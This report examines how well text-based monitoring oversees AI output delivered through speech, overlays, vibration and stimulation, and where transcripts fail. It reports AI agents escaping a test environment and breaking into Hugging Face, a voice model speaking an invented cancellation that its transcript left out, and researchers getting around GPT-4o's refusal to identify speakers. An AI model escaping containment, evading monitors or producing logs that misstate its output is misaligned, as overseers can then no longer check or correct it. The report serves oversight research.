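# Oversight of AI output that reaches people through sound, overlays, touch and stimulation

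## How text-based monitoring works, and what other channels leave out

Oversight of an AI system means finding out what the system does, checking that against what its makers and users intended, and stepping in when they differ. Most of this work consists of people and programs reading the replies a chatbot gives, the commands an AI agent issues, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But AI output also reaches people as a spoken reply, a sound played behind speech, an arrow that smart glasses display over the street, a buzz on the wrist, an electrical current that bends a finger, or a pulse from an electrode in the brain. This report calls each physical route by which output reaches a person a channel. For any channel, an overseer needs to know what reached the person, what record of it exists, and how an outsider could test the system.

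Monitorability is the usual word for how well a system lends itself to oversight. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses an older definition, which is how well one can identify "particular aspects of a model's actions", such as whether it will cause harm. Neither definition specifies what counts as output when a system speaks or vibrates.

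### What monitors read

A monitor is a person or program that checks a system's output or actions during use and can raise an alarm or intervene. Nearly all of the most capable systems have one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), though the rigour varies. Monitors may examine a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal computation.

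The simplest automatic monitor is a classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report that most chatbots in commercial use now have one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. While the reply is still appearing, their own reply guard estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the text so far is unsafe, given the request. It flags the reply if the estimate reaches 0.975 on a single token, which catches short and blunt answers, or 0.70 on two tokens in a row, which catches gradual drift. The application then decides whether to cut the reply off, replace the rest or send it to a reviewer. The guard checks tool calls and retrieved documents only where they appear as text in the reply.

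Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common for one language model to review another's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading the reasoning of a model that thinks in human language gives overseers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. Companies combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence that starts with probes of the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The probes do not depend on text, but they measure activity inside the model rather than the sound that reaches a person.

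UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where overseers can look: internal activations, written reasoning, actions on the outside world, and messages between AI systems. A sound or a vibration would presumably count as one of these actions, but a monitor typically receives only the command that the system issued.

Text-based monitoring also relies on a log, a stored record that someone can use to reconstruct an event later. A chatbot's log is the saved conversation, while an agent's also includes its commands and often its reasoning. Taylor (2026) points out in *Loss of Oversight* that current systems also store their memories and communicate with other systems in text, which makes oversight easier.

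### Audits, red-teaming and investigations

Overseers audit models before release, monitor them during use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses this division for the whole field.

In an audit, someone other than a system's current operator examines whether the system behaved as claimed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company running it. They want auditors to see non-public material such as model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. Outside testers at government institutes in the UK and the US have already found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them.

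However, the proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models, and not those that only build someone else's model into a product. Makers of smart glasses or vibrating wristbands may well fall into the second group. A model could pass a thorough audit at its developer and then reach people through speech software and hardware that no auditor has examined. Brundage and colleagues accept that checks on particular deployments and sectors are needed alongside audits of developers.

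Red-teaming means deliberately searching for harmful or unintended behaviour before it hurts someone. Lenin and colleagues run a weekly exercise against their pair of guards and assign each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. A red team working on a spoken or felt channel would need to consider more components, because the fault may lie in the model, the software that turns its output into a signal, or the device.

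Investigators depend on what was logged. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 text records of the agents' reasoning, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Text suited that case fairly well because the agents did their damage by sending commands to computers. If the harm had reached someone through an earpiece, the same kind of record could have left out what caused it.

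### From the model to the person

Several things happen between a model's decision and a person's experience of it. The table follows three kinds of output along the way.

| Stage | Spoken reply | Label in smart glasses | Vibration cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the words, or generates the audio directly | Chooses a label and an object to attach it to | Chooses "turn left" |
| Rendering software | Sets speed, pitch and pauses | Sets size, position and timing | Converts the choice into a pattern of pulses |
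| Device | Plays the sound at some volume | Draws the label with some brightness and delay | Drives a motor on a strap |
| Sense organ | The ear, which also picks up the room | The eye, which also sees the street | The skin, perhaps under a sleeve |
| Person | Hears an instruction, or half of one | Trusts the label, or misses what it covers | Turns, or takes the buzz for a phone call |

Electrical stimulation acts on the body without the person first having to see, hear or interpret anything. A current through the skin can contract a muscle, and an implanted electrode acts on brain tissue.

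The usual text log comes from the model stage and holds what the model wrote before any software turned the words into a signal. Where a model generates speech directly, the log may hold a transcript made by that model or by a separate speech recogniser, and transcripts can omit speech. The delivered output, which is what the device presented to the person, is created at a later stage.

A chat window displays the letters that the model wrote, so the log is close to a copy of what the reader saw. Typeface and layout have some effect, but they rarely cause harm. Text monitoring works in large part because the log matches the output so closely, and sound, overlays, touch and stimulation lack this close match.

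### Same record, same verdict

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let x be the delivered output and T(x) its text record. Let h(x, c) be the effect of x on a person in context c, where context includes what the person is doing, looking at and able to perceive. A monitor that reads only the record computes its verdict from T(x) and nothing else. Now take two outputs, x₁ and x₂, with the same record:

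T(x₁) = T(x₂), but h(x₁, c) ≠ h(x₂, c).

The monitor receives the same input for x₁ and x₂, so it must treat them alike, even if x₁ is harmless and x₂ is not. A more capable monitor can't distinguish them either. If a monitor decides partly at random, its chance of raising an alarm is still the same for both.

Suppose a voice assistant gives 1,000 replies and 20 of them harm the listener. In 12 of the 20, the words cause the harm. In the other 8, the delivery causes it, and the words match those of harmless replies. A text monitor that never misjudges wording catches the first 12, or 60%. It can catch the other 8 only by flagging their wording wherever it occurs. If each of those 8 wordings also appears in ten harmless replies, the monitor raises 80 false alarms, and only 20 of its 100 flags are for harmful replies.

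These numbers are invented, and 60% is not an estimate of how real monitors perform. But they show how a test can miss a monitor's failures. If the people who label the test data also work from the transcript, they will find only 12 harmful replies, see that the monitor caught all 12, and report a perfect score. Someone has to listen to the replies for the other 8 to be counted.

Lenin and colleagues found a similar problem within text. They gave guards matched pairs, in which one request had both a safe and an unsafe reply. A guard trained on conventional data handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the request and largely ignore the reply. After further training on 106,043 purpose-built replies, the guard's average F1 across six benchmarks, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The training worked because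 the guard's input already included the differing replies. More training can't teach a monitor to detect differences in how a reply is spoken if it receives only the words.

The formal argument is close to trivial. Its importance depends on the factual premise that outputs with the same text but seriously different effects occur often enough to matter.

### Three separate losses

**Detail** is lost when the record leaves out something that the person perceived, and the notation captures this loss more directly than the others. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) examines spoken replies when a user presses the system for a personal relationship. The words often hedge or point to sources of help, and an audit of the transcript would score them as safe. But the voice speeds up, drops in pitch and softens, and listeners notice the shift.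 This is good evidence that delivery can convey a separate message even when the wording is safe. It doesn't show that the softer voice left anyone worse off, which would require measuring h as well as x.

**Context** can be missing even when the recording is perfect. "Go now" is good advice at an empty crossing and dangerous advice a few seconds later. Designers of text monitors already know that an output can look harmless in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces a classifier for requests with one that reads each part of a reply together with the surrounding conversation, which takes about 50% more compute than the earlier system. But the log would still need data from a camera or a position or motion sensor to show that the user was stepping off a kerb. Spoken input also carries information beyond the words, and *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests whether speech models respond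 properly to who is talking, how and where. Even when the risk lies wholly in the words, text safeguards carry over unevenly to speech. Models refuse harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in text, but they leak far more private information.

**Recourse** is a person's ability to reread, quote or contest what the system said. Someone who receives written advice can scroll back, copy a sentence to a doctor or attach a screenshot to a complaint, so each reader can help monitor the system using their own record. A listener has only memory, and someone wearing a vibrating belt would struggle even to identify what to quote. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) comes closest to this point when it observes that a listener cannot skim, and suggests that a model answering by voice must therefore drop parts of a protective reply that would fit in writing. It is a modest further inference that listeners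 are also in a weaker position in a dispute. A complete log at the company does not restore recourse unless the person can access it.

### Hidden reasoning is a different problem

Much current worry about oversight concerns models whose reasoning people cannot read. UK AISI describes latent reasoning architectures, in which a model reasons entirely within its internal state instead of writing its reasoning out. The losses described above concern how output reaches people rather than how a system produces it.

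Unreadable reasoning and output that text doesn't fully capture can each occur without the other. A model might write out every step of an honest plan, and a speech synthesiser might still deliver the result in a tone that frightens the listener. Another model's reasoning might be completely unreadable, even though it prints a sentence that any reader can check. If a model deliberately picks a soothing voice to keep someone talking, its written reasoning may reveal that choice, but it will not reveal that the volume was too low or that a label in the user's glasses appeared a second late.

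### Could software describe the rest?

One objection is that T need not be a bare transcript, because software can describe any sound or image in text for a monitor to read. This is right in principle, since a digital recording is already a string of numbers that could be printed. A richer description gives different records to outputs that would have the same transcript.

*Beyond the Explicit* (2026) describes a working system for dealing with harmful short videos. The system turns a soundtrack into written accounts of the words, the emotional tone and the sound events, which a language model then judges. Software that describes overlays in text takes the same approach.

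How much of a sound's meaning a text description preserves is less certain. *AudioGuard* (2026) pairs a detector for transcripts with a separate detector for the sound itself. On a test of speech, the sound detector judged 83.2% of cases correctly, against 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio, two general models that accept audio. On other sounds it scored 81.5%, against 57.3% and 45.2%. The gap may partly reflect what each model had learned to detect, since Gemini 3 came close on a red-teaming set of synthetic voices, at 73.2% against 79.0%, and general models have improved since these results appeared in April 2026. The specialised detector also lends the objection some support, because software can catch a good deal of what a transcript omits if someone keeps the sound.

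A description has to preserve the differences that change the effect on the person, and its designer must guess in advance which differences those are. Speech at least has a working vocabulary of pitch, pace and mood. It is much less clear how to caption a pulse of current adequately, and a caption can include the context only if a sensor recorded it. The nine cases that follow test how well description works for each channel.

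## Voice assistants and the gap between speech and transcript

More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). When one of these conversations goes wrong, an investigator will usually read the transcript, but its reliability depends on how the assistant produces speech.

### Chained and direct designs

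The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature chained three models together. A speech recogniser turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. Only text passes between the models in such a chain, so the language model never receives the sound of the user's voice. The recogniser may transcribe the user's words wrongly and the synthesiser may mispronounce the name of a drug, but a log of the transcript and the reply shows exactly what the language model received and what it sent to the synthesiser.

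Newer models take in and produce sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that handles text, images and audio, and that answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person would. Such a model doesn't have to write its reply down before speaking. Developers can still get a transcript, but it is a by-product of the speech. *Realtime*, OpenAI's technical reference for developers of voice applications, describes the transcript as a "model-generated transcription of audio output".

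Let W(x) be the words a careful listener would hear in the delivered speech x, and let t be the text in the log. In a chain, the synthesiser makes x from t, so W(x) = t unless the synthesiser or the loudspeaker fails. A direct model emits x and t side by side. W(x) normally equals t, but the model has to get this right each time.

Some systems fall in between. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* recounts how Alibaba trained a text-generating "thinker" and a speech-producing "talker" as one system in Qwen2.5-Omni. OpenAI's GPT-Live models, released in July 2026, go further from the chain. They are full-duplex, meaning they can process the user's speech while talking, and they decide many times per second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. They hand harder questions to a second model in the background, but a log of that model's answer is not a log of the conversation, because GPT-Live does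 the talking. A transcript laid out in turns also suits this kind of exchange poorly, because an "mhmm" in the middle of someone's sentence may encourage them to go on, and its effect depends on exactly when it comes.

### Speech that the transcript left out

In June 2026, a team that had put a voice assistant inside an online survey posted *Bug Report* on OpenAI's developer forum. The assistant was supposed to help participants choose a protection plan for a device from a shop called Buyverse. The team used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to run it on gpt-realtime-2, an OpenAI model that takes in audio directly.

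One participant told the assistant they lived in Germany. The assistant correctly listed six plans for customers in the EU, then offered to help cancel a subscription and gave 7/21 as the expiry date. Nobody had mentioned cancelling anything, and the date had no basis in the conversation. The logged transcript stops after "I", the first word of the sentence about cancelling. It contains 21 of the 41 words the participant heard, and none of those 21 is wrong. The application received no error or warning.

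This report comes from one team, which saw the fault two or three times in about two weeks of testing. The team did not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate a rate. It also did not say whether the missing words came from a recording or from someone's memory. The gap in the log could have arisen in the model, in Azure's service or in the team's code for collecting transcripts. The team asked OpenAI whether the behaviour was known, and whether developers should treat the transcript or the audio as the authoritative output. OpenAI had not replied in the thread by 3 June.

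Even so, the case is close to the worst one for a text monitor, because the transcript omitted the part that was wrong. The broken sentence is only a weak clue, since transcripts also break off when a user interrupts, and a monitor that flagged every unfinished sentence would mostly flag ordinary conversation. OpenAI's documentation lists a status for each response, such as completed, cancelled or incomplete. An unfinished sentence in a response marked "completed" would deserve a closer look, but the team did not report this response's status.

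A real customer might have let a plan lapse because of that date. If they complained, the shop would search its log and find a normal list of plans.

### Text that nobody heard

Transcripts can also include words the user never heard. A direct voice model generates audio faster than the device plays it, so when a user interrupts after three seconds, the device may already hold another ten seconds of audio. The device is then supposed to stop playing and send the server the number of milliseconds the user heard. The server cuts the stored audio at that point and deletes the transcript, so that no unheard text stays in the conversation's history.

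In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, an older thread on the same forum about a GPT-4o voice model, a developer found that this did not work. After an interruption, the transcript still contained a sentence or two the user had never heard, often five to ten seconds of speech. The developer told the assistant to state three facts and to continue if interrupted, then cut in just after the word "First". The assistant resumed with the third fact, and the transcript listed the first two as already delivered. Another user asked the model to count to 50, interrupted at 5 and asked how far it had got. The model gave a number in the twenties or thirties.

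The developer later wrote that the problem had shrunk within a few weeks, but other users kept reporting it. Newer models may behave differently, and anyone with access to one could repeat the counting test in a minute.

If the first two facts had been warnings about a medicine, the log would have included a complete warning that the user never heard. While a sentence missing from the log hides a fault from a monitor, one that was never spoken can give the company a defence it hasn't earned. The extra text also affected the conversation, because the assistant skipped the facts it had supposedly covered.

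### What a developer can keep and compare

The user's half of the transcript may not match what the model heard, because a direct model works from the sound of the user's voice while a separate speech recogniser writes the text for the log. OpenAI warns developers that this text may differ from the model's interpretation and that they should treat it as "a rough guide". If the log shows a sensible question followed by a strange answer, the model may have misheard the question, or it may have heard correctly and answered badly. A reviewer can't tell which from the text alone.

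A saved recording would help, but developers have to arrange for one because the event that closes each response includes everything the model produced except the raw audio. They can save the audio as it arrives or request it separately.

An auditor who has the audio can run an independent speech recogniser on it and compare the result with the model's own transcript. Recognisers make mistakes too, but usually small ones. On clean synthetic speech, a good recogniser gets roughly 2 words in 100 wrong, which is less than one word in a 41-word reply. The Buyverse transcript was missing 20 words, so a check that ignored small differences and flagged large ones would easily have caught it.

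The same check would miss the interruption error, because the saved audio includes speech that the device never played. To catch that error, the auditor needs to know when playback stopped, or needs a recording of the device's audio output. People can also craft audio that recognisers transcribe wrongly, so agreement between two transcripts is weaker evidence when someone has a motive to deceive.

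In July 2026, OpenAI began adding an inaudible watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio, which gave users a little recourse of their own. Anyone can upload a recording to the company's public tool to check for the watermark. A customer who had recorded an invented cancellation could then show that the speech came from an OpenAI model, even if the shop's transcript left it out.

### How OpenAI checks its voice models

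In 2024, OpenAI checked GPT-4o's spoken replies mostly as text. It converted its existing written tests into speech, gave them to the model and scored only the words of the replies, except when testing the sound itself, as with voice cloning. By this measure, the model avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. In the finished product, a moderation model checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation and could block a reply.

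OpenAI did check the audio itself for one problem. During testing, GPT-4o had on rare occasions started to imitate the user's voice, so the company built a classifier that compared the output with the preset voice as the audio streamed, and stopped the conversation if they differed. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. That is impressive, but the task was narrow and had a clear right answer, so the result doesn't show how well software could judge whether a voice is menacing or seductive.

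OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript can miss background noises, sound effects and an unexpected voice. It also restricted erotic and violent speech, reasoning that hearing such material may be more harmful than reading it. But it enforced the restriction by checking a transcript of the user's request, which reveals little about how the reply will sound.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which automatic checks examine the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text or, when the risk is higher, end the conversation. OpenAI also applies the monitoring, review and enforcement it uses for its text models.

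OpenAI built two new sets of tests for these models, one using real audio from users who had agreed to share their conversations and the other using synthetic speech written to target difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer.

| Category | Real prompts: predecessor | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: predecessor | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
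|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

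As OpenAI points out, these scores do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The company built the set of real prompts around cases that the old models had handled poorly, so a new model that was no better overall would still tend to score higher on it. The gains on illicit behaviour are probably too large for this to explain them fully. The drop on emotional reliance was not statistically significant, but it is still the result I'd most want to see broken down by tone of voice.

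Red-teamers from inside and outside OpenAI tested the models without the live checks, so that the checks would not hide weaknesses in the models' training. They began with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. Their tests covered childlike voices, impersonation, speaker identification, inference of sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and distorted audio. Early findings led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The listed categories do not include mismatches between speech and transcript.

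It is unclear whether any part of this arrangement evaluates how a reply sounds. OpenAI writes that it checks "generated outputs" but does not specify whether the checks use audio, a transcript or both. In its tests, it evaluates each "response" for safety but does not state whether the grader receives the audio. The infrastructure shared with text models suggests that the checks rely heavily on transcripts, but that is a guess. A chat service can hold back a sentence until a check finishes, but a voice assistant cannot take back words the user has already heard. OpenAI does not state how much speech gets through before an interruption.

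The answers matter to companies other than OpenAI, because outside developers have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 since September 2026, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

### When audio helps a monitor

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whether a monitor should use the audio, given how much transcripts lose, and got mixed results. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote unsafe replacements in eight categories, such as harassment and deception, at five levels of severity. A synthesiser spoke each replacement in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each differing from its harmless original in a single turn. In a sample, human raters recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe.

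Six models that accept audio then scored the dialogues for safety from 0 to 1, using the transcript, the audio or both. A seventh, LLaMA, could read only text. Let s₀ be a model's average score for the safe dialogues and sᵢ its average at severity i. Sensitivity is the smallest drop at any severity:

sensitivity = min (s₀ − sᵢ), for i = 1 to 5.

If a model's average score is 0.8 for safe dialogues and at most 0.5 for every severity level, its sensitivity is at least 0.3. The researchers also measured how many of the ten pairs of severity levels each model ordered correctly.

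With perfect transcripts, the text-only model, LLaMA, had a sensitivity of 0.457, while the best of the three audio models in the main comparison reached 0.280. But real monitors don't get perfect transcripts. When the researchers used transcripts from Whisper-Large, a leading speech recogniser, LLaMA's sensitivity fell to 0.282, barely above the best audio model's, even though Whisper-Large had got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the harm often lies in a few words, so one error in the wrong place can remove the evidence. A smaller recogniser made more than twice as many errors, yet LLaMA's sensitivity was almost the same, at 0.288. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a transcript is good enough for safety work.

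Audio helped most with ranking severity. Across the models, adding it to the transcript improved the ordering in seven of the eight categories. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from about 0.61 to 0.76 for deception. Audio also partly made up for bad transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered every pair correctly from a perfect transcript but only 40% from Whisper-Large's, and adding the audio raised that to 80%.

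In other cases, audio made monitoring worse. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity was about 0.28 from text and 0.154 from audio alone. Adding sound to the transcript made Qwen2-Audio's verdict depend far more on whether the unsafe turn came first or last, with the average shift in sensitivity rising from about 0.03 to 0.29. A monitor with that weakness could catch a threat at the start of a call and miss the same threat at the end.

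The researchers also reversed the audio in tiny slices, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rise and fall of the voice. Some models' scores still changed, so these models were responding to more than words, although the change did not always improve their judgement.

I don't think this tests whether monitors can detect a harmful tone, because GPT-4o made each target turn unsafe by rewriting its words, so a perfect transcript always contained the harm. The models were also fairly small or are now old. The result does show that a company can't assume that switching its monitor from text to audio will be an improvement. It has to test its chosen model with its chosen recogniser.

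### Spoken and written requests

Speech can also change how a model responds to a harmful request. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 models that accept speech and found that developers had documented safety tests in specified languages for only 11. They then built their own test with 52 researchers, who recorded dangerous requests and social stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

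In the spoken version, a person read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question. The written version made the same request entirely in text. A third version paired the written request with six seconds of silence or background noise. GPT-5.5 then classified the replies of eight models as safe, controversial, unsafe or safe by accident. A reply was safe by accident if the model misunderstood the request and said something harmless.

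Spoken requests had the highest odds of an unsafe or controversial reply, about 2.6 times those of written requests. If a model gave such replies to 10% of written requests, it would give them to about 23% of spoken ones. Attaching a silent recording to a written request made the odds about 1.7 times as high, even though the words had not changed. This effect was clearest in models whose weights anyone can download. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice between speech and text, with odds about 29 times as high for the worst model, Voxtral, as for the best.

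The best of the eight models was gpt-realtime-2, the model in the Buyverse report. Only 1.1% of its replies were unsafe, but 9.9% were safe by accident, the highest share of any model. A low rate of harmful replies evidently doesn't mean that a model understands its users. This kind of test also would not detect words missing from a transcript.

The result doesn't fit well with earlier evidence. OpenAI found almost no difference between text and speech in 2024, and in *VoxSafeBench* deliberate attempts to break the safeguards worked better in text. The studies used different models, and RedVox used real voices and ordinary requests, while VoxSafeBench used synthetic voices. RedVox also split each spoken request between voice and keyboard, which could have contributed to the gap. Savoldi and colleagues avoided fully spoken requests because models understand them less reliably. These differences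 don't explain the results from the silent recordings as easily, and I think those results are the best evidence that audio input itself can weaken a safeguard.

GPT-5.5 judged the replies as text, alongside machine transcripts of the spoken requests, because the researchers considered audio judges too unreliable. RedVox therefore measures how speech affects the wording of a reply, but does not test how the reply sounds.

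The study also shows why outsiders find speech harder to test than text. Only half of the participants agreed to let the researchers publish their recordings. More than half felt more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it than when they wrote it, and many feared that someone would recognise their voice. The researchers suggest a platform where developers would submit models for testing, so that the recordings never have to leave it, but they lacked the steady funding to build one.

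### The case for keeping the chain

A company that wants a trustworthy transcript could go back to the chained design. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Model Hears You*, argue that many applications should, although their main concern is what the model learns about the user. They apply the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each part of a system gets only the information it needs. An assistant that sets timers needs the words of a command but not the speaker's accent, age or mood, which the chained design withholds.

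OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time. With simple changes to the instructions, He and colleagues brought the refusal rate below 17% for each of 12 public figures. When the model did answer, its accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 100%, even though the researchers had removed clips in which the words revealed who was speaking.

In another experiment, 43 synthetic voices spoke the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones. The sample was small, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. In a chain with an accurate recogniser, the model would have received the same text every time, so the voice could not have affected its recommendation.

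He and colleagues found that people could easily get around GPT-4o's training to refuse improper requests. Critics could argue that such training is still the simpler approach, and He and colleagues accept that it might work one day. They also point out that speech is unusually easy to filter because transcription removes the voice and keeps the words, whereas a written description of a photograph usually loses details that the task requires.

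The chain also makes output easier to oversee, because every word exists as text before anyone hears it. A monitor can read the whole reply and stop it in time. The invented cancellation at Buyverse would have appeared in the log, assuming the synthesiser read its text faithfully. The chain does not solve the problem of tone, since the synthesiser still determines how the words sound.

OpenAI describes its own chained system as slow, stilted and prone to losing information between models. A chained system can't assess a learner's pronunciation, as a language tutor must, or detect when a second person is speaking or when the user is a frightened child.

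Direct models do not always use that extra information well. In one part of *VoxSafeBench*, a child's voice asked for help with something that only an adult should do alone. GPT-4o's audio model gave a plain answer every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 59.5% of cases. When text models received the same request with a note that the speaker was a child, one of the most cautious results was a plain answer in only 7.5% of cases. That setup is in effect a chain with a perfect label added to the transcript. A real labeller would make mistakes, and guessing a user's age is the sort of inference that He and colleagues want to restrict. Still, the comparison suggests that a few well-chosen labels could recover some of what a chain loses.

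Developers can also combine designs in one system. A pronunciation tutor could take in the learner's voice directly, write its feedback as text and pass that to a synthesiser. It would respond more slowly and sound less natural than GPT-Live, but its log would contain every word sent to the synthesiser.

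## Tone of voice and background sound that change listeners without changing the words

A voice assistant's voice, and any sound playing behind it, can affect what a listener feels or does even when the transcript is perfect. Researchers can measure that influence with a fixed-wording test, which keeps the words the same, varies only the delivery, and compares people's responses.

### Identical words in altered voices

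In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues (2016) report a very large effect from a simulated emergency call centre in Dijon, France. Experienced dispatchers took a call from a father whose two-year-old had just had a feverish convulsion. An actor had recorded 78 short answers, and during the call an experimenter picked the one that fitted each question. Software had altered the pitch and resonances of the recordings to make two versions, one a semitone lower than the original, so that the father sounded like a larger man, and one a semitone higher, so that he sounded like a smaller one. Neither the dispatchers nor the experimenter knew about the alteration.

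Three physicians had agreed beforehand that the case did not need an emergency ambulance. Yet physicians who heard the deeper voice sent a high-priority vehicle in 88% of calls, compared with 41% for the higher voice. They also rated the case as more urgent and stayed on the line about 40% longer. Dispatch operators without medical training sent a high-priority vehicle in 29% of calls with the deeper voice and 25% with the higher voice.

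Only 34 physicians took part, so the true effect could be much smaller. The percentages correspond to 15 of 17 physicians in one group and 7 of 17 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 19 to 75 percentage points. The operators' result offers limited reassurance, because with roughly 25 people per version the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point shift.

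*The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022) reports that the physicians attributed their decisions to a more urgent medical situation, not to the voice. This matters for oversight because people who misread the cause of a decision in this way have no reason to complain about the voice.

In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016) altered participants' own voices. About 100 people read a short story aloud while hearing themselves through headphones, according to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*. Software played their speech back after about 20 milliseconds, with small changes that made it sound happier, sadder or more afraid. People who heard a happier voice then reported a better mood than a control group, and people who heard a sadder voice reported a sadder one. The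 researchers also found a change in skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. Only 16 participants said they could tell their voice had been altered.

The alterations were slight. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes the software and its standard settings. The happy setting raises the pitch by half a semitone, brightens the sound and adds a quick swoop at the start of each utterance. The sad setting lowers the pitch by 0.7 semitones and darkens the sound. The fearful setting adds a tremor.

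Aucouturier and colleagues left the 16 people who noticed the manipulation out of their analysis. That makes sense for testing a theory about how people read their own emotions, but a company testing a product needs to know what happens to everyone who hears it. Excluding people because of something that happened after random assignment can also make the groups differ in other ways. Even if the sound changes people's mood, it may not change what they do.

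*Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, with 343 and 594 participants, of how people respond when an assistant asks for permission to use their data, as real assistants do. People accepted spoken requests less often than written ones. But changing the speed of just the words "Accept" and "Decline" shifted choices towards acceptance, although the effect was harder to control than the researchers had predicted.

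### AI voices compared with text and with each other

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a much longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four.

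People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every mode. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

The absence of an effect makes a large average harm from the engaging voice over four weeks unlikely, though the trial could have missed a small effect, or a serious one in a few vulnerable people. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each mode had 327 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two modes. In one additional analysis, among people who were highly dependent on chatbots at the start, those who used the engaging voice ended the trial less dependent than those who used text.

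However, the researchers created the trial's two voices by giving the model different instructions, which also changed what it said. Automatic classifiers labelled 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice and 47% for text. The warmer tone and the different wording could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. The researchers acknowledge that they could not easily separate the voice from the content, and recommend that future studies do so.

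In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people received a camera recommendation from an automated agent. A voice that placed emphasis according to what the listener already knew left people with a better opinion of the brand than text did. The paper reports that earlier comparisons of voice and text had mixed results, and suggests that the quality of the synthetic speech may partly explain why.

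Two studies from 2026 show that spoken AI can persuade people, but they don't show how much the voice contributes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, spoken arguments changed people's views more than control conversations did. The audio group had only 24 people, who could also read the transcript as they listened. *The AI's Poker Face* found that voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. It compared people who talked to a model with people who did not, so the words alone might account for the shift.

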